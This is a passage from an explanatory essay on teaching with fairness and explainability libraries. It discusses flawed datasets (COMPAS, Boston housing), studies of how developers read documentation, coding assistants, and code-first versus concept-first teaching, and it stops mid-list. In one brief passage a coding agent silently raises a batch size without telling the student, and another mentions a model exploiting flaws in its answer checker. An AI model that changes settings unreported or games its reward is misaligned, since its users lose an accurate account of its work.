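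They also created replacements from newer census surveys, with tasks on income, employment, health insurance, moving house and commuting. The 2018 income task has about 1.6 million people. Fairlearn's *Adult Census Dataset* now presents this work as the intended replacement for Adult. Fairlearn provides the income data in dollars, so students have to choose a threshold and can see what happens when they change it. Even with the newer data, Ding and colleagues found that a model trained in one state could become more or less fair in another, with no clear pattern.

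COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. The journalism organisation ProPublica collected the scores, criminal records and demographics of people scored by the tool in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 (*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, 2022). The data became famous because two measures of fairness gave conflicting results. The tool had a considerably higher false positive rate for Black defendants than for white ones, but it satisfied predictive parity, which requires that people rated high-risk reoffend equally often in each group. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) analyses this conflict.

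The COMPAS dataset is useful for teaching the disagreement but poorly suited to testing a mitigation algorithm. In *It's COMPASlicated* (2021), Bao, Zhou and colleagues argue that such datasets contain many measurement errors and that results on them support only limited claims about real outcomes. The label is usually a new arrest, which depends on how both the police and the defendant behave. In slides on the paper, Bao and colleagues add that officials may have recorded a person's race by observation, and that features based on criminal history can carry racial bias.

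The files also contain a processing error. To count who reoffends within two years, a researcher needs two years of records for each person and must drop anyone who entered the data too late to have them. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica dropped these people only if they hadn't reoffended. If 100 people entered the data too late and 30 of them reoffended, the files would keep the 30 and drop the other 70, which makes the recidivism rate too high.

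Researchers keep using COMPAS because earlier researchers did. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the objections of Bao and colleagues, but still reports results on COMPAS to allow comparison with an older method. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also uses it, and concludes that fairness constraints don't reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. That result may be right for these data, but Bao and colleagues' criticism applies most directly to claims about criminal justice like this one.

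The Boston housing data have a different flaw. Two economists compiled them in the 1970s to estimate what people would pay for cleaner air. One of the features, B, comes from the share of Black residents in a town:

```
B = 1000 × (share − 0.63)²
```

A town with no Black residents gets 396.9, and one where 63% of residents are Black gets 0. The economists assumed that house prices fall as the Black share of the population rises to 63%, because of white prejudice, and then rise again because of segregation. Fairlearn's *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset* points out that they gave no basis for the 63% figure. The formula also gives 40 for shares of both 43% and 83%, so a student can't always work back to the real share.

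Users reported the problem to scikit-learn's developers in 2020, and the developers removed the dataset in version 1.2. Instead, they recommend data on house prices in California or Ames, Iowa. SHAP's introductory tutorial uses the California data.

Fairlearn keeps the Boston housing data as a teaching example, with an article on the dataset's history and a loading function that warns users about it. This is a sensible use of a bad dataset, but the article's sample code turns off all Python warnings before it loads the data. A student who copies the code without reading the article won't see the warning.

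Even tools advertised as making decisions more ethical used this dataset. In *Naive Bias and Fairness Tooling* (2021), Warmerdam describes finding it in the tutorials for FACET, from the Boston Consulting Group, and CausalNex, from a part of McKinsey. After he reported it on GitHub, FACET's developers replaced the example within a day, and CausalNex's started work on a replacement. He thinks the tutorial writers used well-known data out of habit and meant no harm, which seems likely given how quickly they responded. Fairlearn tries to prevent this by asking contributors to build each example around a real deployment and real harms, "not just a dataset".

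### How practitioners use the toolkits

Lee and Singh (2021) assessed six open-source fairness toolkits, interviewed and surveyed practitioners about their needs, and identified gaps between those needs and what the toolkits offered. Fairlearn and AIF360 were among the toolkits they judged most useful and best documented. But people in interviews and surveys report what they remember doing or expect to do, which may differ from what they do when they use the toolkits.

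Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, watched practitioners use Fairlearn and AIF360. They recruited people who had faced fairness problems in their jobs but had never used a fairness toolkit, and 11 completed the study. Each participant first built a model to decide which Portuguese school students needed tutoring, using about 650 records. Then, in an hour-long interview, they explored both toolkits for about 30 minutes, chose one and tried to apply it while thinking aloud.

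Most participants copied code from the tutorials or documentation, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric or sensitive feature would mean. Seven had first treated the task as regression, which predicts a number such as a grade, but five of these switched to classification after seeing that the toolkits supported it better. One participant switched from linear regression to a decision tree, which changed the kind of question they asked about the students. They did this because Fairlearn's example notebook used a decision tree, and said the change made the notebook easier to follow.

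Seven participants tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive features such as sex. None considered that other features might stand in for the ones they removed. Fairlearn's user guide explains that it is sometimes better to include a sensitive feature, but one participant looking for a quick tutorial went straight to the quick start.

Deng and colleagues also surveyed practitioners online. Of the 39 who answered a question about why they would explore a toolkit, 32 (82%) chose learning fairness concepts and terms. Of the 24 who answered the last question, 14 (58%) said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. These two goals tend to conflict, since the fastest solution is usually code that leaves out the concepts.

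These numbers are small. Deng and colleagues recruited the first participants through personal contacts, and only 21 of the 71 people who started the survey finished it. The time limit may have encouraged copying, although participants said they would do the same at work. Fairlearn has since replaced the dashboard that some participants relied on, and its quick start now uses a different dataset and metric.

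The study can't show whether conceptual guidance changes what people do, because everyone had access to the same documentation. Deng and colleagues recommend warnings and short explanations at the point where a user makes a choice, but they didn't test them. A researcher could test these by giving half of a class the current quick start and the other half a version that requires them to name the likely harm before the code will run, then comparing which metrics the students choose and how they justify their choices.

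## How students read documentation, alone and through coding assistants

When researchers watched practitioners try Fairlearn and AIF360, most of the practitioners copied their code from the documentation. Copied code often runs, but the person who copied it may be unable to adapt it later or notice when it gives a misleading result. In *A Theory of Robust API Knowledge*, Thayer, Chasins and Ko (2020) described what that person still needs to learn and tested parts of their theory on 54 students.

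### Three kinds of API knowledge

Thayer and colleagues divide knowledge of an API into three parts. Domain concepts are ideas that exist outside the software, along with the library's names for them. Execution facts describe what each function does with its inputs. Usage patterns show how several pieces of code work together, why they are arranged that way, and where a programmer can change them.

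Their main example is ThreeJS, a library for 3D graphics on web pages, which a programmer uses to draw a ring. The same three parts apply to SHAP:

| | ThreeJS: drawing a ring | SHAP: explaining a tree model |
|---|---|---|
| Domain concept | The mathematical name for a ring is "torus" | A Shapley value averages a feature's effect over all orders |
| Execution fact | `TorusGeometry` makes the ring from six segments by default | `TreeExplainer` fills in unknown features differently if it gets no background data |
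| Usage pattern | Combine a shape and a material into a mesh, then add the mesh to the scene | Choose background data, pass it to the explainer, then plot the scores |

A code example is only part of a usage pattern, because it doesn't explain why each call is needed. For instance, a programmer can draw a rectangle on a web page by copying two lines that call `rect` and then `stroke`, without knowing why the second is there. A comment could explain that `rect` only defines a path, that nothing appears until the program calls `stroke` or `fill`, and that `fill` would colour in the rectangle. The programmer could then draw something else. A tutorial that follows Procida's rules would omit most of that comment.

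People with robust knowledge have the concepts, facts and patterns that their goal requires. Those with brittle knowledge lack some of them, so they have trouble modifying or repairing the code. Thayer and colleagues note that people can sometimes infer a missing part from the others. For example, someone who knows what a torus is can guess what `TorusGeometry` does.

A default is harder to infer, because the argument that would change it doesn't appear in the example. A student who reads `shap.TreeExplainer(model)` can't tell from this call that the function also accepts background data.

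### An experiment with 54 students

Thayer and colleagues recruited 46 undergraduates and eight doctoral students who knew JavaScript but hadn't used the four libraries in the study. Besides ThreeJS, these were d3.js for charts, Natural for analysing text and OpenLayers for maps. The students had 15 minutes with each library to extend a small program. They received example code that was close to what they needed but had to be adapted, and they couldn't look anything up online.

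The researchers attached notes to the example code, with separate notes for concepts, facts and patterns. Each student worked on one library with no notes, one with a single kind, one with two kinds and one with all three. The combinations varied between students, so the researchers could compare students who had a given kind of note for a library with students who didn't. The notes had these effects on overall progress:

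| Library | Concept notes | Pattern notes | Fact notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| d3.js | Less progress | More progress | No clear effect |
| Natural | No clear effect | More progress | Less progress |
| OpenLayers | No clear effect | No clear effect | Less progress |
| ThreeJS | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

If the notes had made no difference, 12 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce fewer than one significant result on average. The table has five, three of them negative, so some of the effects are probably real. The d3.js results are less reliable than the others. Students solved those tasks in unexpected ways, and two researchers who graded the same work independently agreed exactly on only 38% of it. They dropped some students' results and graded the rest again together.

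Thayer and colleagues also compared students by how many kinds of notes they had. Having all three kinds helped students with ThreeJS, which had long example code and unfamiliar concepts. With OpenLayers, students who had one kind made less progress than those who had none. The two OpenLayers example maps were short and showed every feature the tasks required, so the notes probably just took time to read.

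The time limit makes these results hard to apply to a course. Nobody finished all the tasks for any library, so every minute of reading left less time for coding. A student who spent five minutes on a definition might have written less code but remembered more a week later, but the researchers didn't retest the students.

After each library, students rated how far they agreed with the statement "I understand what this line does and its purpose in the larger ..." for each line of the example. Concept notes raised these ratings for ThreeJS and lowered them for Natural and OpenLayers. The lower ratings may be more accurate, because a student who reads that a line involves an unfamiliar idea may realise that they understood it less well than they thought. The study didn't test actual understanding, so we can't tell whether this happened.

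### The ring that came out as a hexagon

One step in the ThreeJS tasks required students to draw a smooth ring, but `TorusGeometry` uses six segments by default, which makes the ring a hexagon. The researchers had deliberately left the smoothing arguments out of the example code, but the fact notes listed them.

Among the 36 students who reached this step, those with fact notes were much more likely to complete it. One student without them complained that the example showed only "default initialization with 1 argument" and said they could not find the setting for the number of segments. Another worked out the arguments by reading the library's compressed source code, which programmers rarely try to read.

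The researchers chose to analyze this step because the notes seemed to have made a difference there, so the size of the effect is probably exaggerated. Of everything in the study, this step still most closely resembles the problem with defaults in SHAP or TRL, though it was an easy case. The students saw a hexagon on the screen where they wanted a circle, so they knew something was wrong and could look for a setting to fix it. By contrast, integrated gradients with an unsuitable baseline produces a chart that looks normal.

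The students' comments also show a difference between what they wanted and what helped. Counting each student's work on each library separately, students without fact notes asked for facts in 58 of 106 cases, those without concept notes asked for concepts in 34 of 108, and those without pattern notes asked for patterns in only 10 of 106. Yet pattern notes were the only kind that significantly improved overall progress on any library. Students easily notice when they don't know what an argument does, but they are less likely to notice when they don't know why the code is in a certain order, particularly if they already have a working example.

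Some students described having brittle knowledge. One said that comparing their code with the example helped them duplicate it, but that extending it to something new was very difficult. Another called the first OpenLayers task essentially copy and paste, and said they had finished it without understanding why the code worked.

### What people ask about TensorFlow's documentation

People who can't extend an example often ask about it on the question site Stack Overflow. In *One Documentation Does Not Fit All*, Thirimanne, Lemango and colleagues (2025) studied 405 questions there about the documentation for TensorFlow, a machine learning library from Google. Of these, 124 came from a random sample of 1,000 TensorFlow questions and the rest from a keyword search. Two researchers read each question and its replies to work out what had caused the question.

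| Cause of the question | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Examples that lacked exceptions or alternatives | 64.3% |
| Unclear text | 28.0% |
| Missing documentation for a setting or configuration | 4.2% |
| All other causes | About 3.5% |

Most questions in the largest group came from people trying to apply a documented example to a different case. One developer wanted to switch between training and validation data of different shapes, but the guide covered only datasets of the same shape. This is a drawback of Procida's advice to leave options and alternatives out of tutorials. Two-thirds of the questions were about tutorials, so many people seem to look for alternatives there, even if, as Procida might reply, they belong in a how-to guide.

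About 25% of the questions concerned error messages, 8.6% (35 questions) were about choosing parameter values, and only five were about interpreting output. Misinterpreting output could still be common, because people write to Stack Overflow when they know they have a problem, and someone who accepts a plausible result sees no reason to ask.

TensorFlow's developers label tutorials as beginner or advanced, which could in principle direct students to explanations at the right level. The tutorials on FGSM and integrated gradients are both labeled advanced. Thirimanne and colleagues found that the beginner tutorials were slightly easier to read, averaging 58 on a 100-point readability scale, compared with 54 for the advanced ones. Plain English usually scores from 60 to 70.

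The "beginner" and "advanced" labels on tutorials don't seem to separate readers by experience. Among 392 people who had linked to a TensorFlow tutorial in a question, those who asked about beginner tutorials had about the same reputation on the site as those who asked about advanced ones. Reputation is an imperfect measure of skill, and people who post questions may differ from those who only read. But a developer who assumes that readers of an "advanced" page already know the concepts could easily be wrong.

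### Explanations that students don't open

More explanation helps only if students read it. In *A Field Study of Developer Documentation Format*, Nassif and Robillard (2023) measured how often they do. They added explanations to 126 code examples for a third-year software design course, and 326 students in two sections took part. Their interactive format, Casdoc, shows the code with small markers, and students hover over a marker to open a note. The plain format shows the same explanations as comments in the code.

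After excluding students who only tried the site briefly, the researchers had data on 204. Most of them opened at least one note during the course, but few did so regularly:

| | First section | Second section |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 54 | 150 |
| Students who opened any note | 65% | 77% |
| Views of a code example in which the student opened a note | 18% | 14% |
| Notes that no student opened | 42% | 61% |

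These figures may be low because students often needed no help with the examples, which came from a textbook whose author had written them to make sense by themselves. Nassif and Robillard conclude that hidden notes avoid distracting readers, but warn that the format may hide information readers don't know they need.

That warning applies to baselines and background data. A student who has never heard of a baseline has no reason to open a note about one, so its readers will mostly be students who already suspect that the choice of baseline matters and who need the note less.

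Small visual details also affected which notes students opened. The site marked some notes with blue underlines and others with grey brackets in the margin. The brackets made up 37% of the markers but accounted for only 16% to 18% of the notes that students opened from a marker in the code. Developers therefore can't assume that readers will notice a warning added to a documentation page.

The website gave students the interactive format by default when they joined the study, and 178 of the 204 never used the plain one. Nassif and Robillard conclude from this that students overwhelmingly preferred the interactive format, but some of the 178 may never have thought about the choice. The 26 students who tried both formats are better evidence. Only six of them kept the plain format until the end, which supports the researchers' conclusion but with a much smaller sample.

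The researchers didn't measure learning. Students who never joined the study could still read the plain versions, and in the second section, 55% of document requests came from outside the study, though web crawlers made some of them.

### Systematic and opportunistic readers

Some people read about a library before they use it, and others start coding at once and look things up when they get stuck. Meng, Steinhardt and Schubert compared the two approaches in *How Developers Use API Documentation* (2019) by watching 11 professional developers use an unfamiliar API that connects online shops to delivery companies. The developers had up to 70 minutes for five tasks, such as creating a return label or booking a pickup.

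The researchers classified four developers as systematic. These developers explored the API before starting the first task, began each task with a clean example and read the relevant sections carefully. Another four were opportunistic. They started almost immediately, reused their code from the previous task and often guessed at values without checking them. The other three didn't clearly fit either group.

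All together, the developers spent about half their time in the documentation. The function reference took up 18% of the total time, pages of code examples 21% and the page on concepts 8%. This seems to support the common belief that most programmers skip concepts, but the average hides very large differences:

| Approach | Share of each developer's documentation time spent on concepts | Average |
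|---|---|---|
| Systematic | 0%, 2%, 29%, 49% | 20% |
| Opportunistic | 0.4%, 13%, 23%, 43% | 20% |

The equal averages are partly luck, since each group has only four people, but the range within each group is wide. A teacher therefore can't assume that careful students will read the concepts page, or that impatient ones won't.

Prior knowledge seemed to affect speed more than reading style did. The five fastest developers all worked in online retail and could guess, for example, that a return shipment was an ordinary shipment with one setting changed. Two of them were systematic, two were opportunistic and one was unclassified. Two of the five had hardly opened the concepts page, probably because they already knew the concepts. A student who first meets Shapley values in the SHAP documentation doesn't have that prior knowledge.

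Meng and colleagues recommend explaining each concept beside the task that requires it, and repeating the most important points as comments in the code, because opportunistic readers may skip the surrounding text. In SHAP, this could look like:

```
# Without background data, SHAP uses counts stored in the trees instead.
# Deleting this argument can therefore change the scores.
explainer = shap.TreeExplainer(model, data=background)
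```

The comment takes two lines and stays with the code when a student copies it. It also contains all three of Thayer's components. The student learns the term "background data", what the function does without it, and which part of the code to change.

Johnson (2019) goes further in *How to design API documentation for opportunistic behavior*. He thinks documentation writers often write for systematic readers, and might do more good by improving search, troubleshooting and error messages for opportunistic ones. Error messages reach people who read nothing else, but they appear only when the software can detect a problem. A default that doesn't suit the student's question usually doesn't trigger one.

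### How often people keep defaults

Unexplained defaults matter more if people often keep them. *Improving the Learnability of Machine Learning APIs by Semi-Automated API Wrapping* has the most detailed count of how often they do. Reimann and Kniesel-Wünsche collected 92,402 programs from competitions on Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the most accurate model. Of these, 41,867 used scikit-learn.

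For 2,467 of the library's public parameters, or 57%, the researchers found at most one value in the whole collection. This doesn't mean that users keep 57% of the defaults they encounter. The figure appears to include parameters of the 47% of public functions that nobody called. It also counts a parameter of one obscure function as much as a parameter used in thousands of programs.

A more informative example from the paper is the `copy_X` parameter of `Lasso`, a type of linear regression. This parameter protects the user's data from being overwritten, and its default is `True`. It was `True` in all 748 calls in the collection, including three in which the programmer had typed the value.

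Those three programmers, or whoever wrote the code they copied, had at least seen the parameter. The other 745 calls could come from people in quite different situations:

- They read about the parameter and agreed with the default.
- They knew about it and didn't think it worth checking.
- They had never heard of it.

The code is the same in each case, so counting the programs that use defaults can't show how many people know that a choice exists. Once students have printed the explainer object, as in the Politecnico di Torino lab, a teacher could find out by asking them to name another option and predict how it would change the scores.

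Unknowingly keeping a default setting is often harmless. In *Importance of Tuning Hyperparameters of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Weerts, Müller and Vanschoren (2020) studied hyperparameters, which are settings the user chooses before training, such as C in logistic regression. They compared default values with tuned ones on 59 datasets and found that leaving certain hyperparameters at their defaults was no worse than tuning them, and sometimes better than a short search for good values. However, they used their own procedure to find reasonable defaults, so the result may not apply to a library's defaults.

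*High Per Parameter* (2022), which covers 26 machine learning algorithms, similarly concludes that for many of them, users shouldn't expect tuning to bring much improvement on average. But the defaults did poorly on some datasets, more often with some algorithms than others.

These results support scikit-learn's policy of sensible defaults for prediction. They can't show whether a default is sensible for an explanation, an attack or a fairness metric, because both studies compared settings by how well the models predicted. Kaggle competitors also have more reason than most students to look for better settings, which could raise their rank.

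### Learning from a coding assistant

Many students now ask a coding assistant, a language model that writes and explains code, before they open any documentation. This helps people work faster. *Echoes of AI* (2025), a paper on assistants and software maintenance, summarises an experiment in which Weber and colleagues gave 24 people three Python tasks, one with GitHub Copilot, one with a chat assistant based on GPT-3 and one with ordinary web search. People completed more requirements per minute with either assistant than with web search.

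The second was a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank with about 100 participants. Those with an assistant finished Python tasks 42.3% faster on average, and those less proficient in Python benefited most. Beginners therefore have the strongest reason to use an assistant but are also the least able to spot questionable choices in its code.

*Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023) comes closer to measuring what people learned than a test of speed does. The researchers recruited novice programmers through after-school coding and STEM camps in Canada and gave some of them access to OpenAI Codex, an early code generator. Those novices wrote code faster and better, with less frustration. They did no worse than the others when they modified code by hand, or later when they worked without the generator.

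This is good evidence that assistants don't necessarily stop beginners from learning. But the novices were learning introductory programming, where running a program often shows whether it is right. With a library such as SHAP, a student can get working code and a chart without learning that the scores depend on the background data. To check whether the student has learned this, a teacher would have to take away the assistant and ask what would happen to the scores with different background data.

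Experienced developers disagree about assistants as teachers. *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) reports on interviews with developers and a survey in which 119 respondents said they used AI to learn new technologies. Some interviewees valued it for discovering alternative methods without having to research each one. However, many survey respondents found new technologies harder to understand with AI. Others said the answers often had the wrong level of detail, and one wouldn't use AI as a primary source of learning.

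These are people's opinions of assistants from 2024 or earlier. Current assistants can run code and look up documentation, so they may give better answers. They may also do more of the work themselves, which would give the student less reason to read anything.

### Whether an assistant explains the default

Whether an assistant passes on an unexplained default or explains it depends partly on the student's request. If a student types, "Explain my random forest with SHAP," a short script that calls `shap.TreeExplainer(model)` and draws a chart would fully satisfy the request. If the student instead asks how SHAP handles unknown features when there is no background data, the assistant can explain the path-dependent method, write code for the alternative and compare the two sets of scores on the student's own data, which a fixed documentation page cannot do.

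The second request is much more useful, but a student can make it only if they already know the feature exists. Casdoc's hidden notes had the same weakness. Unlike the notes, an assistant can bring up the choice without being asked. Students can encourage this with a general request that requires no knowledge of the library, such as "List every default in this code that could change my conclusion." They would still need to check the list against the reference page, because the assistant might leave something out or describe an older version of the library.

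Assistants are probably most reliable when readers know what they don't understand. The Stack Overflow user who had working SHAP code but couldn't find out what a masker was would now get an answer in seconds, as would most of Thayer's students who wanted to know what an argument did.

Version changes are a greater risk. Language models learn from existing code, and much of the SHAP code online predates the 2024 change to what `shap_values[1]` contains. An assistant that follows the older usage may write code that plots the wrong numbers without raising an error. A student can reduce this risk by telling the assistant which version is installed and giving it the matching release notes.

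An assistant that learns from existing code could also recommend whichever library appears most often in it. A library with many old tutorials, such as CleverHans, isn't necessarily a good choice for a new course.

### Documentation for assistants

Some developers now write documentation for assistants as well as for people. A website can include an `llms.txt` file, a short index of its most useful pages for language models, and can offer copies of those pages in Markdown, a plain text format, without menus or other page elements. Developers can also package instructions for coding agents, assistants that carry out several steps by themselves. These packages, often called skills, typically contain recommended steps and example code for a particular task.

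All of this can help an assistant find current function names, but it doesn't improve the content. A Markdown copy of the GRPO page would still have the example that confuses "code" with "coding". If a skill for SHAP recommends `TreeExplainer` without mentioning background data, every student whose agent uses the skill may get the same unexplained default. If a widely used skill instead told the agent to ask which comparison the student wants, that one sentence could reach many people who would never open the reference page.

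The warnings that TRL's developers plan would put some of this guidance into the software's output. Hugging Face gives three examples in the announcement of version 1.0:

| What TRL would detect | What the warning would suggest |
|---|---|
| The run uses only 34% of the graphics card's memory | Raise the batch size from 4 to 16 |
| Rewards within each group are almost identical | Revise the reward function |
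| For 43% of updates, the model has moved outside the clipping range | Lower the learning rate |

The second warning is the best for teaching. It states what went wrong and why the model can't learn from it, and the student has to think about the reward function to fix the problem.

A coding agent might raise the batch size from 4 to 16 to speed up a run without telling the student. If nothing else changes, each update then uses four times as many answers. The student might compare the result with an earlier run and attribute the difference to something else. Students who let an agent act on warnings should have it record each setting it changes.

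Clipping has no effect in a default GRPO run, so the third warning would not go off even if the model drifted far from its starting point.

Hugging Face also wants TRL to report when a model is drifting or exploiting flaws in the program that checks its answers. These reports would be more useful for safety, but neither is among the three examples. With beta at its default, TRL has no reference model to measure drift against, so the developers would have to measure drift another way or print a message at the start of training that the KL penalty is off.

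## Teaching from the software or from the concept

A teacher who assigns a library's documentation can have students run the code in the first hour and learn what it does later, or teach the method first and introduce the library once students could write a simple version of the method themselves.

### Starting with working code

fast.ai, which offers free online courses in deep learning, is probably the best-known example of starting with code. In the first lesson of its main course, students train an image classifier, and they learn the mathematics later, when they need it. Its founders, Jeremy Howard and Rachel Thomas, point out that children play baseball before they know all the rules. The course asks for some programming experience but only school mathematics.

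*Teach, Don't Tell* (2013), an essay on writing documentation, compares teaching software to teaching guitar. A guitar teacher starts with three chords and a few simple songs, because a student who had to learn 150 chords first might lose interest. In software, an early result also shows students that the program works on their computer. The essay treats this introduction as one short part of the documentation. A much longer part has to turn the beginner into an expert, one idea at a time, but many quick starts aren't followed by one.

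The best evidence on access for people without advanced mathematics comes from Fiebrink's *Machine Learning Education for Artists, Musicians, and Other Creative Practitioners* (2019). She taught an online course and two university courses with Wekinator, a program that lets people train models by giving examples instead of writing code. A musician can record a few hand positions, label each with a sound, train a model and immediately play it as an instrument.

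Fiebrink's first lecture does teach a concept, that a learning algorithm uses training examples to create a model, which then turns inputs into outputs. Later lectures explain two simple algorithms in full and the others mainly through pictures, with few equations. So her courses keep the ideas but leave out most of the mathematics. Many people who argue about "theory first" treat the two as the same thing.

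Online students learned what the software could do before they learned when to use it. After the first lecture and a short exercise with the software, they proposed uses for machine learning in art or music. Fiebrink examined 30 proposals, and 27 included a feasible use. Only 6 of those 27 seemed to need machine learning, and in 3 it probably wouldn't have helped.

In a later, harder task, ten undergraduates drew flow charts for choosing an algorithm, with 110 questions in total. Forty of these, such as "Would you like to classify by boundary or by nearest data point?", couldn't be answered without first trying the algorithms. The students knew how the algorithms differed but often couldn't turn that knowledge into a plan. Some were troubled to hear that experts also choose by experiment.

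The groups were small and had no comparison class, and the ten undergraduates chose to submit their charts for a grade. The setting also makes the results hard to apply to safety methods. A musician can hear when a gesture produces the wrong sound, and can change the gesture if the model fails to learn it. Fiebrink notes that students can work around failures like this, so a finished project is a poor test of what they understand. Someone explaining a loan model with SHAP has no such immediate sign that a score is wrong, and can't change the applicant to suit the model.

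Starting with the software also gives students practice with tools that researchers use. Someone who wants to evaluate language models will eventually have to learn Inspect or a similar tool. Even people who recommend writing algorithms from scratch usually expect students to know PyTorch or TensorFlow, since few courses have time for students to build everything themselves.

### Starting with the concept

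Understanding a method still helps when a student changes libraries, and the change can matter more than students expect. *Do Not Take It for Granted* (2022) compared the scikit-learn, caret and WEKA versions of four machine learning algorithms. The algorithms were deterministic, so chance couldn't explain any differences. Across 105 cases, the libraries' predictions differed 95% of the time on average. That figure doesn't measure the size of the differences, some of which may be tiny. But a student who knows only an algorithm's name can't work out where any difference comes from.

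Concepts also help students notice a wrong result. In *Spinning Up as a Deep RL Researcher*, an essay for people entering reinforcement learning, Achiam (2018) warns that "broken RL code almost always fails silently". The program runs, but the agent (the model that acts and collects rewards) doesn't learn. Sometimes students can find the mistake only by knowing exactly what the code should compute and looking for the line that does something else. He therefore advises them to write as many of the main algorithms as they can, which he calls by far the best way to understand them. This is an experienced researcher's opinion, and he cites no study of learners to support it.

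*Challenges of Spinning Up* (2023), by a programmer who wrote six such algorithms, contains a good example of a silent failure. One of them, DDPG, learns to predict the total future reward from each situation. Its training target is:

```
reward + γ × (1 − d) × predicted future reward
```

Here γ is slightly less than 1, so that later rewards count a little less, and d is 1 if the episode has ended. The programmer set d to 1 whenever an episode stopped, even if it had only reached its time limit. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step, γ is 0.99 and the predicted future reward is 100. If the time limit stops the episode, the target should be 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. With d set to 1, the target is 1, so the program trains an agent that was doing well as if it had just died.

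The programmer found the mistake after a lot of work, and the algorithm then worked as expected. Someone using a finished library would have avoided this bug but might never have learned that the two kinds of ending differ.

Writing code from scratch has drawbacks, though. In *Pong from pixels without reading Pong from Pixels*, another learner describes agents that sometimes took hundreds of episodes to start learning. The learner couldn't tell whether the code had serious bugs or the algorithms were just sensitive to their settings. The programmer who fixed DDPG decided afterwards that consulting existing code sooner would have been better.

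Writing algorithms also does not make students aware of methods that no library offers. A student who implements six algorithms knows those six. *Challenges of Spinning Up* lists several subjects outside the six, such as learning a reward function from behaviour and learning from a fixed set of old data. The programmer knew about them from university lectures and research papers. A teacher who wants students to know what a library leaves out has to tell them or assign a survey of the field.

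### What studies of teaching can settle

Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied the related question of whether beginners learn more from worked examples or from solving problems themselves. In experiments published in 1985, John Sweller and Graham Cooper gave algebra students either worked solutions to study or ordinary problems to solve. Those who studied worked solutions later solved problems faster and with fewer errors, but only when the problems had the same structure as the examples.

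Sweller and Cooper's findings support giving beginners an example before asking them to write their own code, but a library tutorial differs from the worked algebra solutions they tested. Those solutions show every step, whereas `shap.TreeExplainer(model)` hides nearly all of them. A short program that computes Shapley values for the two-feature model would be much closer to a worked solution. The limited transfer that Sweller and Cooper found is also a concern, because students usually copy a tutorial to use it on a different problem.

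Evidence from machine learning courses is thinner. *Deeper Learning By Doing* (2021) recommends teaching students both to write code from scratch and to use libraries, based on experience with a deep learning course that taught both. Students started by learning the mathematics of logistic regression and writing it from scratch. Code written from scratch gives students another way to describe an algorithm, alongside drawings and equations, but it is inefficient and prone to errors. The course had no comparison group that used only libraries.

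*Integrating machine learning concepts into undergraduate classes* (2022) compared teaching machine learning projects alongside the normal course material with teaching through workshops, using quizzes at the start and end of a semester. Students preferred the side-by-side version, but the workshops appeared to teach more. The study didn't compare libraries with code written from scratch, but it shows why a teacher shouldn't choose between them by asking students which they enjoyed, and the motivation students get from early results is easy to mistake for learning.

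*rl_rob* (Altahhan, 2026) describes a compromise from a master's course at the University of Leeds. Students who write everything themselves spend much of the course on code for environments and plots, while those who use a framework can't see the learning happen. Altahhan's library, also called rl_rob, supplies the environments, experiments and charts, and students write or modify the rule that updates the agent. They also have to predict how it will behave and explain the result, since a coding assistant can now produce a standard algorithm on request.

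Several hundred students have used the library over five years, and Altahhan says they engage more deeply when they code the update rule itself. He plans a structured evaluation but hasn't published one. Students can switch from Q-learning to a neural version by changing one class name, as in scikit-learn, but his assignments require them to explain the difference.

The better order probably depends on whether students would notice a mistake. If they would see or hear it, as in Fiebrink's courses, they can safely start with the software and learn from what goes wrong. With feature attributions, attacks and learned rewards, they first need to understand the concept well enough to question a plausible result before relying on it. Teaching them that much may take only 20 minutes and a two-feature example.

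### Spinning Up in Deep RL

In November 2018, OpenAI released *Spinning Up in Deep RL*, documentation that combines the two approaches. According to its *Introduction*, OpenAI wrote it partly for people who kept asking how to start contributing to AI safety. Papers often left out important details, and the available code was hard to match to the equations. OpenAI intended Spinning Up to connect the two.

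OpenAI's *Welcome to Spinning Up in Deep RL!* lists a three-part introduction to the theory. It starts with terms and kinds of algorithms, then derives the policy gradient, which tells a program how to change an agent's weights to increase its average reward. For an agent that makes one choice, the derivation is short. Let π(a) be the probability of action a and R(a) its reward. The average reward J and its gradient are:

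```
J  = Σ π(a) R(a)

∇J = Σ ∇π(a) R(a)
   = Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) R(a)
   = average of [ ∇log π(a) × R(a) ]
```

The third line uses the fact that ∇log π(a) equals ∇π(a)/π(a). The last line is an average over actions the agent takes, so a program can estimate it by running the agent, without trying every possible action. The documentation gives code for this simplest version straight after the derivation.

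The introduction then proves that ∇log π(a) averages to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. A programmer can therefore subtract a constant from every reward without changing the average gradient. If two actions earn rewards of 101 and 99, sampling either one strongly increases its probability. Subtracting 100 makes the rewards 1 and −1 and the gradient estimate much less noisy. Reinforcement learning researchers call this constant a baseline, but it is unrelated to the baselines in Captum.

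GRPO uses the same idea when it subtracts the group's mean reward. A student who worked through this proof in 2018, before any library offered GRPO, could have understood that part of its formula when the method appeared in 2024.

### Code that leaves things out

Spinning Up includes six algorithms, among them PPO and DDPG. Each has one file for its main logic and another for supporting functions, and the algorithms share almost no code. OpenAI kept the files similar to each other and as close as possible to pseudocode, so a student who understands one algorithm can move easily to the next.

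To keep the code simple, OpenAI left out some techniques that improve performance. For instance, none of the algorithms rescales the agent's observations, and the code for soft actor-critic (SAC) omits regularization terms from the original. The documentation warns readers to be careful about using the code for scientific comparisons. This handles the simplification well, because students learn that something is missing and what not to do as a result.

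A student who wants to reproduce published results still needs those details. *Challenges of Spinning Up* reports that getting PPO to work was difficult, especially on Atari games, and required consulting OpenAI's older code and a blog post that lists 37 implementation details. The written description of DDPG also omitted the distinction between the two kinds of ending.

OpenAI's *Exercises* contains two problem sets. In the first, students fill in missing pieces of algorithms. For example, they write a function for the log-likelihood of a normal distribution, and a program checks it against a correct version. The second is more unusual because students study failures:

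- They run TRPO, an older relative of PPO, with 80 training steps per update for the part that predicts future reward, and again with none. Each version runs with three random seeds.
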